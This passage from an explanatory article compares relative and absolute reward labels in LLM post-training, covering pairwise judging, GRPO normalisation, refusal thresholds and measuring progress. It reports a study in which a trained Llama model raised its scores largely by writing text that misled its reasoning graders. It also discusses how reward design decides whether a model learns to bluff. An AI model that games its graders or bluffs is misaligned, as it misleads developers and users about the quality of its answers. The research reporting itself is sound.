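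Judging answers in all possible pairs beat judging them one at a time on every measure, although the margins of error overlap for creative writing. Groups of three did best only on the hard prompts. But the formats also differ in how much grading they use. With all pairs, each answer's reward is the average of 14 scores instead of one, and averaging reduces noise in any format. Nobody ran the obvious control of scoring each answer alone 14 times. Both benchmarks also use comparisons, and Bansal and colleagues found that comparisons can favour answers chosen by a comparison-trained reward model.

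The same study trained Qwen3-1.7B with a ready-made 8-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry reward model, which scored each answer once. The trained model reached 43.0 per cent on AlpacaEval, 6.0 on hard prompts and 8.4 on creative writing. A reward model fitted to comparisons can come close to the all-pairs result on one benchmark without comparing answers during training.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern whether graders scored answers from 0 to 9 or chose the better of two. Llama 3.1 8B, trained with graders that didn't reason before judging, learnt to score well with its own grader but did badly with a stronger one. When the graders reasoned first, the model did well with both, but largely by writing text that misled them, so the high scores don't show that its answers were better. Training with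 comparisons took about six times as long as training with scores on the same hardware. Ranking a whole group of answers would need only one call to the grader, according to *RewardAnything* (2025), though the prompt still gets longer with every answer.

### Where relative labels fall short

Training on relative labels can't teach a chatbot that all its answers are unacceptable. If four answers score 2, 2, 3 and 2, GRPO gives the third a signal of +1.73, the same as if the scores were 8, 8, 9 and 8. This is useful when a model is still learning a hard task, because the least bad attempt is a step forward. But GRPO discards the overall level even when the scores collected are absolute, so a developer has to check the raw scores separately to see whether any answer is good enough to use.

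*HelpSteer2-Preference*, by Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, excluded the label "neither response is valid" from training. This was the only preference label that showed whether the responses were acceptable, rather than which was better. *RLBFF* (2025) instead tests reward models trained on yes-or-no labels. For helpfulness, "yes" means that all three annotators found the answer mostly or perfectly helpful.

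Refusing, or admitting ignorance, depends on the size of the differences between scores and not only on their order. Suppose a chatbot should answer a question only if it is at least 75 per cent sure. A developer can give a right answer 1 point, "I don't know" 0 and a wrong answer −3. If p is the chance of being right, attempting an answer earns on average

p − 3 × (1 − p) = 4p − 3

which is above 0 only when p is above 0.75. A grader that compares answers will prefer a right answer to "I don't know" and "I don't know" to a wrong answer. An attempt then beats "I don't know" with probability p, so attempting pays whenever p is above 0.5. The developer can make wrong answers as costly as they like in the instructions, but the order of the three outcomes stays the same, and so does the threshold.

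Dividing by the standard deviation can shift the threshold even with absolute scores. *Honesty Is a Race* considers a model that can bluff for a small, certain reward or answer honestly for a larger, uncertain one. If GRPO only subtracts the mean, and the model bluffs equally often on every question, the reward sizes and the average chance of success determine whether it learns to bluff or answer honestly. If GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, the result also depends on the group size, how often the model already bluffs and how much the questions vary in difficulty.

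Relative rewards are also a poor measure of progress, because the average win rate in a group stays at one half throughout training. Liu, Yu and colleagues therefore tracked their comparison-trained models by comparing the models' answers with those of a fixed model, GPT-4o. An average absolute score can show progress if the grader stays the same, but it can also rise while the work gets worse, as it did with the dark images. If two training runs use different Bradley–Terry reward models, comparing their average rewards is meaningless, because each reward model has its own arbitrary zero point.
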